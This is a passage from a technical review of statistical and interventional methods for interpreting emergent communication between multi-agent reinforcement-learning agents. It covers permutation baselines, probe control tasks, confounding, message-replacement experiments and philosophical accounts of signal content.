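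The error may have misled many neuroscientists into believing that certain neurons represent the value an animal places on an action. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, and the usual regression classified 42 percent of them as value neurons. Doubling the length of the experiment did not help. In real recordings from rats, the usual regression classified 32 percent of the neurons as value neurons, but only 3.6 percent passed when a neuron had to match the values from its own session better than those from other sessions.

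Researchers who study agents usually have thousands of short episodes, which gives them some protection because chance correlations in different episodes tend to cancel out. But a trend that recurs in every episode remains. The furniture-lifting agents start at random places and walk toward the television, so they are more likely to be near it late in an episode. A message weight that only increased with time would therefore predict nearness to the television.

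Suppose an agent sends symbol A at every step in the second half of each episode and never in the first. The target is visible in 20 percent of steps in the first half and 80 percent in the second. Comparing steps with and without A then gives an odds ratio of 16 and a coefficient of 2.77. A signal that really depended on seeing the target could give the same numbers.

The researcher can find out by pairing messages with the wrong episode:

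1. Fit the regression to the real data and record how well it fits.
2. Shuffle the message sequences among the episodes, so that each episode's facts line up, step by step, with messages from a different episode.
3. Refit the regression and record the fit again.
4. Repeat the shuffling and refitting about a thousand times, and count how often the shuffled data fit at least as well as the real data.

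In the example, every episode has the same message sequence, so shuffling messages between episodes leaves the coefficient at 2.77. If the agent instead sends A in 90 percent of the steps in which it sees the target and 10 percent of the others, the real coefficient is 4.39. Using messages from the wrong episodes lowers it to about 1.19, which the trend alone can produce.

Harris calls this the session permutation method. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* reports that the method had a false positive rate of about 5 percent on simulated neurons, as expected for a test at the 5 percent level.

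Swapping messages between episodes requires sequences of equal length. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* describes cutting every session to the length of the shortest one. This would waste most of the data from the furniture-lifting agents, whose episodes can end within 17 steps or last as long as 250. It would be better to swap messages only between episodes of similar length, and within the same room. If agents in large rooms tend to see the television less and also send smaller weights, swaps between rooms would destroy that pattern, and the real data would seem to contain a link specific to each episode. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) favours deliberate misalignment of this kind, but warns that every permutation method makes assumptions about what the data would look like without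 a relationship.

Facts that the simulator chooses at random, such as where the television starts, allow a stronger test. The researcher can redraw the starting position many times by the same rule and check whether the agent's first message fits the real position better than the redrawn ones. Later in the episode, what the agent sees depends on its own earlier actions, so simple redraws no longer work. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) describes tests for experiments with this kind of feedback.

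### Accuracy that comes from the probe

A flexible probe can be accurate because it has memorised its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, out of 45 categories, from the list of numbers that ELMo, a neural network, produces for each word in a sentence. In the control task, they gave each distinct word a random category, which it kept wherever it appeared. These categories have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

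| Probe | Real categories | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it was much better at memorising.

The furniture regressions have at most six coefficients each, so capacity is not a serious concern for them. It would be for a probe of the lifting agents' beliefs, which are lists of 512 numbers. A linear probe with 512 inputs and an intercept can fit any yes-or-no labels for 513 points, unless the points have some special arrangement. Suppose a researcher had 500 episodes and wanted to predict a fact that stays the same throughout each one, such as which half of the room the television is in. The probe could do very well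 on the training data just by memorising each episode's label, and only a test on new episodes would reveal this.

Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear how to design control tasks for properties other than those of single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that would suit time steps. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed, which happens more often for states from early in the reasoning. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can still use the position but nothing else. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. With agents, the researcher would shuffle a fact's values among episodes at the same time step. This is useful for comparing accuracies,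 but it breaks up the sequence of facts within each episode, so the wrong-episode test is better for judging significance.

Control tasks have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74 percent of the random categories right, although other tests had suggested that it could learn little by itself. Each random category depends on the word's identity, and the network's numbers contain that information. A high score on the control task therefore does not prove that the probe learned the categories entirely by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

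Belinkov also describes comparing a trained network with one with random parameters. Probes can decode a surprising amount from random networks, because the numbers inside them still depend on the input. Likewise, even an untrained agent's talk weight varies with its camera picture. A researcher could feed the trained agents' recorded observations into an untrained copy of the network and fit the same regression to the messages it produces. If these messages predicted visibility almost as well as the trained agents' messages, the regression would be poor evidence that the agents had learned to signal it.

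### Information that the network does not use

A probe can also detect information in a network's activity that the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, the main verb of every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe of one of these networks still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on sentences in various tenses. Always giving the same answer would have been right 50 percent of the time.

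Much of this information came from word representations taken from an earlier system. When the researchers started from random ones instead, the accuracies fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, still above the baseline. In an artificial task, they inserted a letter into half of the strings at random, and a probe could detect it far more often than chance.

Messages may also contain such incidental information. Ravichander and colleagues found less of it in networks with fewer hidden units, so a message of one or two numbers may contain less of it than a long one. But Lowe and colleagues found that a narrow channel does not guarantee positive listening. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing something in the network or its input.

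### Omitted causes and overlapping inputs

A message can predict an action only because both depend on something that the regression leaves out. In this invented example, whether the agent lifts depends on whether it can see the target, and the message makes no difference:

| | Share of steps | Agent sends A | Agent lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target visible | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Target not visible | 50% | 10% | 2% |

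The agent lifts in 45 percent of the steps with message A and 7 percent of those without it. A regression with only the message as input therefore gives an odds ratio of 11.3 and a coefficient of 2.43 for A. Adding visibility as a second input reduces that coefficient to zero.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe for a concept can do better than chance even when a neural network's activity does not contain the concept, as long as the activity contains something correlated with the concept. The probe was more accurate when the correlation was stronger.

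When the missing cause is added to a logistic regression as a remedy, the change in the message's coefficient can be misleading. Suppose that message A raises the probability of a lift from 0.20 to 0.50 when the partner is far away and from 0.80 to 0.94 when the partner is close. The odds ratio is about 4 in both situations. If the situations are equally common and A is equally frequent in each, the pooled probability rises from 0.50 to 0.72, an odds ratio of only about 2.6. Adding the partner's distance would therefore raise the coefficient for A even though distance is unrelated to whether the agent sends it. Comparing predicted probabilities, averaged over the same steps, avoids this problem.

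Correlated inputs cause a different problem. If two inputs have a correlation of r, the variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.95 this factor is about 10, so the standard errors are more than three times as large. The model may predict well without showing which input is responsible. Some probes make this worse by penalising the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to exactly zero. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that such probes choose arbitrarily among correlated inputs. A researcher who used one on a long message might conclude that a single number in it carried the meaning, then find a different number after resampling the episodes.

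It is also risky to conclude that a message is about one fact and not another because only one of the two coefficients is significant. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that encoded the probability of choosing an action. This probability was correlated with the values of both available actions, but for 38 percent of the neurons only one correlation was significant, so the standard analysis classified them as representing the value of that one action. To show that a message tracks visibility rather than distance, a researcher should directly compare the message's relationships with the two.

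### Precision, size and choice of hypothesis

A coefficient can be highly significant even when the effect it describes is small. In the pickup model for the training rooms, agent 0's reply weight has a coefficient of −0.04 and a standard error of 0.006, which puts it almost seven standard errors from zero. But when this weight is the smaller of the two replies, raising it across its whole range would multiply the odds of a pickup by only 0.96. Recording four times as many episodes would halve the standard error but leave the effect just as small.

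A significant result is weaker evidence if the researcher ran many tests to find it. Someone who compares a message with 20 facts unrelated to it, each at the 5 percent level, has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one significant result if the tests are independent. The researcher can reduce this risk by choosing the facts using some episodes and testing them on others, or by using a stricter threshold, such as 0.25 percent for 20 tests.

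Jain and colleagues drew their hypotheses from one plotted episode and tested them on thousands of episodes, so a coincidence in that one episode can't account for the results. They also refitted the models in unseen rooms, which was a good check but allowed every coefficient to change. Applying the training-room models to the new rooms unchanged would have been a stricter test. For instance, when both of agent 0's weights are 0, the training-room distance model gives a probability of 0.59 and the refitted one gives 0.52, so the training-room model would have overestimated the probability for such messages.

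### One pair of agents, one code

All the episodes used in a furniture regression appear to come from one trained pair of agents. They can show precisely how that pair uses its messages, but they are a sample of only one learned code.

Even the sign of a coefficient can change between training runs for trivial reasons. If someone exchanged the lifting agents' two vocabulary items, along with the parameters that produce their weights, the agents would send exactly the same messages and earn the same rewards. But the weight on the "first" item would now be 1 minus its old value. Writing t′ for the new talk weight, the distance model for the training rooms would change from

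log-odds = 0.35 + 1.23t₀ − 0.35r₀

to

log-odds = 1.58 − 1.23t′ − 0.35r₀

Training starts from random parameters, so chance determines which item gets which use. If two runs learned the same code with opposite labels, their talk coefficients would average to zero. The researcher can avoid this by matching the labels on some of each run's episodes and estimating the coefficients on the rest. Doing both on the same episodes would make even noise look consistent. Accuracy on held-out episodes does not depend on the labels, so it is easier to compare across runs.

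The codes can also differ in substance. One pair might signal nearness in the talk round, another might do so in the reply round, and a third might rely mostly on its cameras. This could happen even when the task stays the same, since Wu and Xiao found that symbols from one run were almost useless to a receiver from another.

To find out how often training produces a pattern, the researcher has to repeat the training with new random parameters and new episodes, then fit the same regression to each pair of agents. If the pattern appears in all n runs, the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound on how often it arises is 0.05^(1/n). This is 5 percent for one run, so a single result is compatible with a pattern that rarely arises. The bound is 55 percent for five runs and 74 percent for ten.

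Harris describes a similar limit for studies that record different neurons in each session. Such data can show that a population of neurons is related to behaviour, but not which neurons are responsible. Several training runs can likewise show that agents tend to signal visibility, even if no particular symbol signals it in every run.

### A protocol for a sound regression

1. **Held-out episodes.** Before fitting anything, set aside whole episodes, preferably from rooms that the agents have not seen. Use the remaining episodes to choose the facts, the message features and any product terms.
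2. **Base rate.** Report how often the outcome occurs, and check that the average fitted probability matches it.
3. **Clustered errors.** Resample whole episodes to get the standard errors, and report the effect on probabilities over the range of messages that the agents actually send.
4. **Calibration.** Apply the fitted model, unchanged, to the held-out episodes. Group the steps by predicted probability and compare each group with what happened. For example, the outcome should occur in about 70 percent of the steps to which the model gives a probability of 0.7.
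5. **Wrong-episode baseline.** Refit the model with messages from other episodes of similar length in the same room, and report this result next to the real one.
6. **Several training runs.** Train at least five pairs from different random starting points, repeat the analysis for each, and publish the results separately as well as together.

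## What changes when the messages are altered

A regression can meet every condition in this protocol and still describe messages that no agent acts on, because it relies on the messages that the agents happened to send. To find out what a message does, a researcher has to change it. This is easy in a simulator, where the researcher can pause an episode, give the receiver a different message, keep everything else the same, and compare the receiver's next action with the original one.

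### Messages that nobody received

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on matrix games, in which two players act at the same time and a table lists what each earns for every pair of actions. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a familiar example. Before acting, one agent sent a symbol and the other replied with another. Sending a message did not reduce an agent's payoff, and both agents could see both payoff tables. The games had two, four or eight actions per player, with vocabularies of 4, 6 and 10 symbols. The agents' payoffs differed, so their interests overlapped only in part.

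When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to signal. In most games they settled on a single action, so they had no choice of action to communicate. Lowe and colleagues then drew new random payoffs for every round, which made each agent's behaviour harder to predict. Each agent's messages then began to predict its next action.

The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, a score that they took from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In their version, it is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its next action a:

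SC = Σ p(a, m) · log[ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ]

Here p(a, m) is the share of rounds in which the agent sends m and then does a. The score is zero if the message carries no information about the action. With four equally common actions, it can't exceed log 4, or about 1.39.

In the two-action games, the score was 0.202. The same formula gives 0.19 for the invented agent that sent symbol A in 80 percent of the steps when the target was visible and 20 percent of the steps when it was not. The real messages were therefore about as closely linked to the sender's action as symbol A was to the target. The logistic coefficient for symbol A and the target was 2.77.

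Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents under three altered conditions:

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Untrained message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the scrambled condition, a random symbol replaced each message before either agent saw it, throughout training. Nothing an agent sent could affect its partner or the rewards, yet speaker consistency hardly changed. In the four-action games, it differed from the default by 0.023, well within the standard error of 0.094. The rewards were also about the same, at 1.60 with scrambled messages and 1.63 without.

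A logistic regression on the scrambled agents would therefore have shown a strong and precise link between each agent's symbols and its next action, and that link would have replicated in new games and new training runs.

### How a shared trunk creates the link

The agents in the first three conditions had a shared trunk, meaning that the same network layers fed both the message output and the action output. Lowe and colleagues explain the correlation by what training does to these layers:

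1. The trunk converts the payoffs into a list of numbers, 60 of them in the four-action games.
2. The action output gives each action a score, which is a weighted sum of these numbers. Weighted sums can only separate groups that lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Training therefore pushes the trunk to produce clearly different numbers for situations that call for different actions.
3. The message output computes a score for each symbol from the same numbers, using its own weights.
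4. Since the numbers already differ according to the coming action, the symbol scores tend to differ too, even if the message weights are random.

In an invented example, the trunk produces (x, y) = (2, 0) before action 1 and (0, 2) before action 2. The message output has random weights that give symbol A a score of 0.3x − 0.5y and symbol B a score of −0.1x + 0.4y. Before action 1, A scores 0.6 and B scores −0.2, so the agent sends A. Before action 2, A scores −1.0 and B scores 0.8, so it sends B. The symbol predicts the action perfectly even though the message weights are untrained. With other random weights, the same symbol might score higher both times, so the correlation is usually weaker.

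The last two rows of the table support the explanation. Agents whose message output was never trained still had a speaker consistency of 0.428 in the four-action games, while separate networks reduced it to 0.124. Lowe and colleagues also gave some agents a memory of the previous five rounds and trained them with a different algorithm. Their four-action scores were lower but had the same pattern, at 0.130 by default, 0.127 with scrambled messages and 0.019 with separate networks.

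They write that speaker consistency disappears completely with separate networks. This is roughly true of the two-action and eight-action games, but the value of 0.124 is about eleven standard errors above zero. A likely reason is that the separate networks still see the same payoffs, so a feature that affects the action can also affect the message.

The furniture-lifting agents also have a shared trunk, so the link between an agent's reply weight and its own pickups could arise the same way, even though their channel as a whole was useful.

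### The causal influence of communication

To measure positive listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication. It is the mutual information between a message and the receiver's next action when the experimenter sets the message. Their algorithm has these steps:

1. Generate a new game and give both agents their observations.
2. Feed the receiver every possible message m in turn, and record the probability p(a|m) of each action.
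3. Multiply by the probability p(m) that the sender would send this message in this game, which gives p(a, m).
4. Add these products over all the messages to get p(a), the receiver's average probability of each action.
5. Put the three quantities into the formula for speaker consistency.
6. Repeat for many games and average the results.

If the receiver takes the same action after every message, the result for that game is zero. If two messages are equally likely and each leads to a different action, the result is log 2, or about 0.69.

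The third step causes a problem when the sender's code is perfectly consistent. In any given game, the sender then uses one symbol with probability 1 and the others with probability 0, so the formula gives zero even if the receiver would follow every symbol. Weighting all messages equally avoids this.

Lowe and colleagues probably did use equal weights, judging by the values they published for 1,000 test games:

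| Actions | Value with no influence | Average value | Difference | Games within 2% of no influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.386 | 1.408 | 0.022 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 1.792 | 1.797 | 0.005 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 0.000 | 99.9% |

The measured influence should be zero when messages have no effect, but here it equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size (log 4, log 6 and log 10). The formula would give this result if every message had the same weight and the program divided by that weight one time too many. The error adds the same constant to every game, so subtracting that constant gives the true influence.

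The averages are better evidence than the percentages in the last column, because 2 percent of a high floor is not a tiny amount. In the two-action games it allows an influence of 0.028, which is enough for an action to have a probability of 39 percent after half of the messages and 61 percent after the other half. On average in those games, the messages' information about the sender's action (0.202) was about nine times their influence on the receiver's (0.022). In the four-action games the ratio was about a hundred.

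The agents ignored messages that could have told them what their opponent was about to do. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict the opponent's action, either from everything an agent received or from the last hidden layer of its network. Leaving out the opponent's message barely changed the probes' accuracy. Both agents could see both payoff tables, which already contained nearly everything the message could have added.

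The same test would suit the furniture-lifting agents when they can see each other. If adding the reply to an agent's camera input and memory did not help a probe predict the partner's pickup, the agent would gain little from using the reply.

### Averages that hide listening

*Social Influence* also introduced instantaneous coordination, which uses the same formula as speaker consistency but pairs one agent's message with the other agent's action. Because it pools all the rounds before comparing messages with actions, it can miss a receiver that depends on every message, even though it seems to measure listening without any intervention.

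Lowe and colleagues give the example of a sender that always truthfully announces its next action and a receiver that always chooses the best response. With random payoffs, the best response to a given announcement is action 1 in some games and action 2 in others. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of game:

| | Receiver's action after A | Receiver's action after B |
|---|---|---|
| First kind of game | 1 | 2 |
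| Second kind of game | 2 | 1 |

Over all games, the receiver takes each action half the time, whether the message is A or B. Instantaneous coordination is therefore zero, even though the message determines the action in every game. Causal influence, which compares messages within each game, would be 0.69.

Regressions can mislead in the same way. In the pickup model for the lifting study, the partner's talk weight had a coefficient of 0.00, but agent 0 may still have used the partner's talk messages. It might have attempted a pickup after a high weight in some positions and after a low weight in others, or used the message to decide which way to walk, which the model does not predict.

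Instantaneous coordination can also overstate how much the receiver uses the messages when both agents can see the same things. Both agents in Lowe and colleagues' experiments saw the payoffs, so a sender's symbol could correlate with the receiver's action even if the receiver did not use the symbol. The measure is therefore not sufficient evidence of positive listening in such cases, although Lowe and colleagues list it as sufficient.

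Even when influence is measured causally, an average over time can hide when it occurs. In *Social Influence*, agents received an extra reward for influencing others with their messages. An agent's influence was above its own mean in fewer than 10 percent of time steps, so most of it came in short bursts. *Social Influence* attributes this to agents listening to a speaker only when doing so benefits them.

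### Replacing messages at chosen moments

Wolff, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments*, used interventions to locate such moments. In one game, two agents that can't see each other defend a wall against two balls. In the other, they have to reach targets before a countdown runs out. At each step, an agent receives the message its partner sent one step earlier.

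The researchers gave the receiver every other possible message and measured how far its action probabilities moved from the original ones. They called a step sensitive if the largest change exceeded a fixed threshold. They then replaced messages with noise at only the sensitive steps, only the other steps, or all steps. Episodes end when the agents miss a ball or target, so longer episodes mean better performance. For agents that sent one symbol at a time, the average lengths were:

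| | No noise | Noise at insensitive steps | Noise at sensitive steps | Noise at all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball game | 844.0 | 803.1 | 443.9 | 460.4 |
| Target game | 231.1 | 256.4 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

Noise at the sensitive steps did about as much damage as noise everywhere, while noise at the other steps did little or none. The messages mattered only when the agents had to coordinate, much as Patel and colleagues' navigator ignored the oracle once its goal was in view. (The pattern was much less clear for target-game agents that sent four symbols at a time, whose episodes were short even without noise.)

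A regression over all time steps mixes sensitive steps with insensitive ones, so Wolff and colleagues fitted their decoders only to the sensitive steps. From the one-symbol messages alone, they predicted which agent was higher on the screen with 68.3 percent accuracy. Jain and colleagues could have refitted their furniture models the same way, so that the coefficients described only messages that affected a receiver.

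Wolff and colleagues' agents have no memory, so a changed message can directly affect only the next action. The furniture agents have memory, so a changed message might also alter what they do many steps later. A test on them should measure the immediate change in action probabilities and then let the episode continue.

Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, defined listening more strictly by counting the replacement messages that would change an agent's behavior. An agent listens "with sensitivity s" if at least s alternative messages would make it behave differently from the message it received. The original definition requires only that the agent behave differently than it would after an empty message, so an agent could satisfy it by reacting only to whether the message is empty.

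### Silence and the missing baseline

Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on the seemingly simplest intervention, switching off a trained channel, because neural networks can fail when their inputs differ from those in training. An agent that has never received an all-zero message may behave badly after one, even if the usual messages contained nothing useful. The unfamiliar input would then have caused any fall in reward.

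The objection applies to the furniture agents. With a vocabulary of two, every message they receive lies on the line between two learned vectors, because the message weights add up to 1. A list of zeros almost never lies on that line. Setting the weight to another value that the agents often send would be a much fairer test.

Silence is less of a problem if the agents have encountered it before. Wu and Xiao cut off communication by replacing incoming messages with a silence token, but their agents could already choose to stay silent during training.

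Training a second set of agents without a channel avoids unfamiliar inputs, and Lowe and colleagues recommend it for measuring how much communication adds. In Wolff and colleagues' ball game, agents without a channel levelled off at a reward of about 25, while those with one passed 100. The two tests can disagree, as they did in the target game, where agents that had learned to use messages did worse under constant noise than agents that had never had messages. The noise test therefore measured how much the trained agents depended on their messages, which was more than the messages had added to their performance.

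Retraining agents without a channel can't identify which messages matter or what they are about. It can also miss communication entirely, since the retrained agents may earn the same reward by settling on a convention. But the comparison remains common. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures positive listening by the gain in reward with communication enabled, and illustrates it with one episode of a hunting game. One agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message, and at the next step an agent that can't see turns around and heads for the prey. The second agent can't have been reacting to the sight of the prey, but it might have turned without the message. Rerunning that step with a different message would have shown whether the message made it turn.

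### Real messages about something else

A comparison with silence also combines two effects, that of receiving any message at all and that of receiving this particular one. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separated them in language models that pass each other internal activity instead of text. They compared a receiver's accuracy with no message, with the sender's message about the current problem, and with the sender's message about a different problem. If U is accuracy, then

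U(current) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(current) − U(other)]

The first bracket is the effect of a message with the wrong content, and the second is the effect of the right content. For the smaller of two models, the results in percentage points were:

| Problems | Total effect | Wrong content instead of silence | Right content instead of wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
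| Competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |

In school arithmetic, communication seemed to do nothing because two real effects almost cancelled out. In competition mathematics, more than half of the gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The samples were small (100 and 60 problems), and the 95 percent interval for the 6.67 points ran from 0.42 to 12.50. In arithmetic, both effects had the opposite sign for the larger model, although neither was clearly different from zero.

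For the furniture agents, the equivalent of the second bracket would be to give the receiver a reply from a similar stage of another episode. The receiver would then act on the wrong message, which it doesn't do in the wrong-episode baseline for regressions, so the comparison would measure how much the message affects the receiver's actions.

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, similarly used a purpose-built task to change a symbol while keeping the state fixed, and compared accuracy when messages were true, shuffled or missing. Liu presents this as a causal test and does not claim that the symbols have a meaning in human language. This limit is right because replacing a message shows how the receiver responds to it, but not what made the sender send it.

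### Moving the goal

To test the sender, the researcher has to change the environment and see whether the message changes. Kajić, Aygün and Precup (2020) did this for every possible goal in *Learning to cooperate*. The sender sees where the goal is on a five-by-five grid, but not where the receiver is, and sends one symbol at the start of the episode. The receiver starts in the centre, sees its own position and the symbol, and has to reach the goal.

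After training, Kajić and colleagues put the goal on each free square in turn and recorded the symbol the sender chose. The symbols divided the grid into connected regions. In one wall layout with three symbols, one symbol covered everything to the left of the centre. With four symbols in a grid of four rooms, the regions matched the rooms.

A further test gave the receiver each symbol on each square and recorded its preferred move. In an empty room with four symbols, each symbol had its own region and sent the receiver through every square of that region once before it revisited any. With nine symbols, most stood for all the goals along one shortest path.

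These results are more convincing than a regression on ordinary episodes because the experimenters chose the goals and symbols themselves, so no hidden third factor could have produced the match. The effect of the goal was also unusually easy to isolate because the goal was the sender's only input. In a furnished room, moving the television changes its distance, whether it is visible, and the rest of the camera image.

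Kajić and colleagues also trained groups of five senders, each contributing one symbol without knowing the others' choices. They replaced one sender's symbol with a random one and measured the loss over 1,000 episodes. The loss ranged from 28 to 88 percent, depending on the sender. A few of the groups with very large losses had one dominant sender, whose two symbols divided the grid in half. A regression that gave all five symbols similar coefficients would not have shown that sender's dominance.

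Changing a fact can test the sender and the receiver together. In one task in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), the first agent knows which table entry it needs, and the second has the table. The first has to request the entry, the second has to send back the right code, and the first then answers. The experimenters change an entry in the table but not the first agent's own information. If the final answer changes to the new code, the fact must have travelled through the messages.

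Changing facts that should make no difference is just as important. Wu and Xiao changed an agent's own state and, separately, its partner's, and counted how often the agent's most common message changed. A message about the sender's state should change when that state changes, but not when the partner's does.

### Agents trained to signal and listen

In *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) made signaling and listening training objectives by adding one term to each agent's training, to make it easier for a speaker and a listener to discover a code together.

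The speaker's term uses entropy, H, which measures how unpredictable a message is:

L_signal = −λ · H(message overall) + (H(message given the speaker's history) − H_target)²

Training makes this loss as small as possible. The speaker does well if it uses all its symbols about equally often but its choice in any particular situation is fairly predictable. The listener's term is

L_listen = −Σ |π(a | history with messages) − π(a | history without messages)|

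It rewards the listener for acting differently because of the messages. Neither term specifies what a symbol should mean.

In the first experiment, the speaker and the listener each saw a handwritten digit, and the listener had to name the sum. In the second, one agent could find treasure at the bottom of one of four tunnels but only the other could reach it. The researchers trained 50 pairs under each condition and counted the runs that did better than was possible without communication:

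| Added training terms | Digits | Treasure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signaling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the speaker for its influence on the listener, but none of the 50 runs with digits succeeded. They point out that a speaker can influence a listener with symbols unrelated to the digit it sees, so rewarding influence alone does not encourage informative messages. A similar objective has helped in other designs. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) reports that agents trained without a causal-influence term needed almost twice as many interactions to match those trained with one.

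Such training makes the matching measures less useful as evidence. A listener that earns a bonus for reacting to messages will react to them, whether or not this helps with the task. For these agents, a researcher needs to check that the reaction suits the content of the message.

Eccles and colleagues first decoded the messages in the treasure game, then altered them. In a typical pair, one symbol meant that the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75 percent of the time. After 100 steps of an episode, the researchers overrode the channel and sent that symbol constantly. The collector then reached the tunnel in 36.1 steps on average, compared with 100.6 without the override. In the best pair, the corresponding symbol shortened the time from 85.4 steps to 41.3.

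The furniture studies lack this step. A second comparison, with a different symbol held constant, would have made it stronger. In an ordinary episode the treasure may be in another tunnel, which would explain a late arrival by the collector, and any constant message might change how it searches.

### Tests for the furniture claims

Each claim that Jain and colleagues drew from their regressions has a matching intervention:

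| Claim | Intervention | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting: a high talk weight signals that the television is near or visible | Move or hide the television | The sender's talk weight changes with it |
| Lifting: small reply weights coordinate the pickup | Change the reply that agent 0 receives | Agent 0 lifts more often after a small weight |
| Moving: the talk and reply weights together signal that the sender sees the television | Erase the television from the sender's camera picture | The weights change as the sighting model predicts |
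| Moving: a small reply weight signals readiness to move the television | Block the sender's path, then change the reply its partner receives | The sender's weight rises when its path is blocked, and the partner moves the television more often after a small weight |
| Moving: a large reply weight asks the partner to pass | Change the reply that agent 1 receives | Agent 1 passes more often after a large weight |

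The first test could also separate the effects of nearness and visibility, which the regressions left open. The researcher could slide the television away from the agent while keeping it in view, then put it back and hide it behind a screen. The first step of an episode is the best time to do this because the agent has no memory of where the television was.

The pickup model gives a prediction for the second claim. If its coefficients describe cause and effect, lowering the partner's reply weight from 1 to 0 while agent 0's own weight is 0 should multiply the odds of a pickup by about three. If both agents are only reacting to the same view of the television, the odds should stay the same. Changing agent 0's reply would not test this, because an agent's reply can't affect its own action in that step.

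In the moving study, the reply affects the receiver's action by two routes, the belief and the network that selects a joint pattern, and the researcher should alter it on each route separately. If agent 1 passed more often only when the large weight entered the pattern network, the reply would be working mainly as a control input. If agent 1 also passed more often when the weight entered only its belief, it would have learned to respond to the reply as a message. When the altered weight enters the pattern network, both agents' copies of the network should receive it, or the agents may draw different patterns and fail for that reason alone.

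## From correlation to meaning and intent

After running the regressions and altering the messages, a researcher still has to describe the result in words. Jain and colleagues wrote that one agent "wishes" the other to pass, which is a claim about what the agent wants as well as what its signal predicts. Whether any evidence could support such a claim depends on what it takes for a signal to mean something, and philosophers have several accounts of this.

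### Information in a signal

Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, points out that a signal in Lewis's signaling game can carry information about both the state the sender has observed and the act the receiver will choose. This shifted the emphasis of Lewis's work from coordination to information. Zubek and colleagues counted 138 uses of "coordination" in Lewis's book and 7 in the published version of Skyrms's, and 11 uses of "information" in Lewis's and 358 in Skyrms's.

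A signal carries information about a state if the state is more or less likely given the signal than it is in general. As Godfrey-Smith (2012) explains in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, Skyrms treats the content of a signal as a list with one entry for each state:

log₂( P(state | signal) / P(state) )

The invented agent sends symbol A in 80 percent of the steps when the target is visible and in 20 percent of the others. If the target is visible half the time, the entries for A are 0.68 for "visible" and −1.32 for "not visible". In the larger building, where the target is visible in 5 percent of steps, the same rates give entries of 1.80 and −0.20.

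Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver needs to know how the world probably is, not how far the probabilities have moved. The content could instead be the list of probabilities given the signal, which is ⟨0.80, 0.20⟩ in the original example and ⟨0.17, 0.83⟩ in the larger building. A well-calibrated logistic probe produces these probabilities when it predicts the state of the world from the message. Under either definition, a regression measures informational content directly.

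Informational content is limited because it does not depend on whether the signal is useful. Skyrms notes that a signal can carry the maximum information about both state and act even when the receiver always chooses the wrong act. Informational content also provides no way to class a signal as mistaken. In the larger building, the many steps with an A but no visible target count toward the content of A just as much as the few with a visible target.

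### Content that depends on success

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, propose a second kind of content, which they call functional content. It depends on why the agents keep using the signal, so it exists only when a process such as learning or evolution is holding their habits in place. The calculation starts from a baseline, the average payoff when the receiver does the best it can without signals. For each state in which both agents do better than this, the entry is

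P(state | signal) × (gain over the baseline)

If the two agents gain different amounts, the smaller gain counts. The entries are then scaled to add up to 1.

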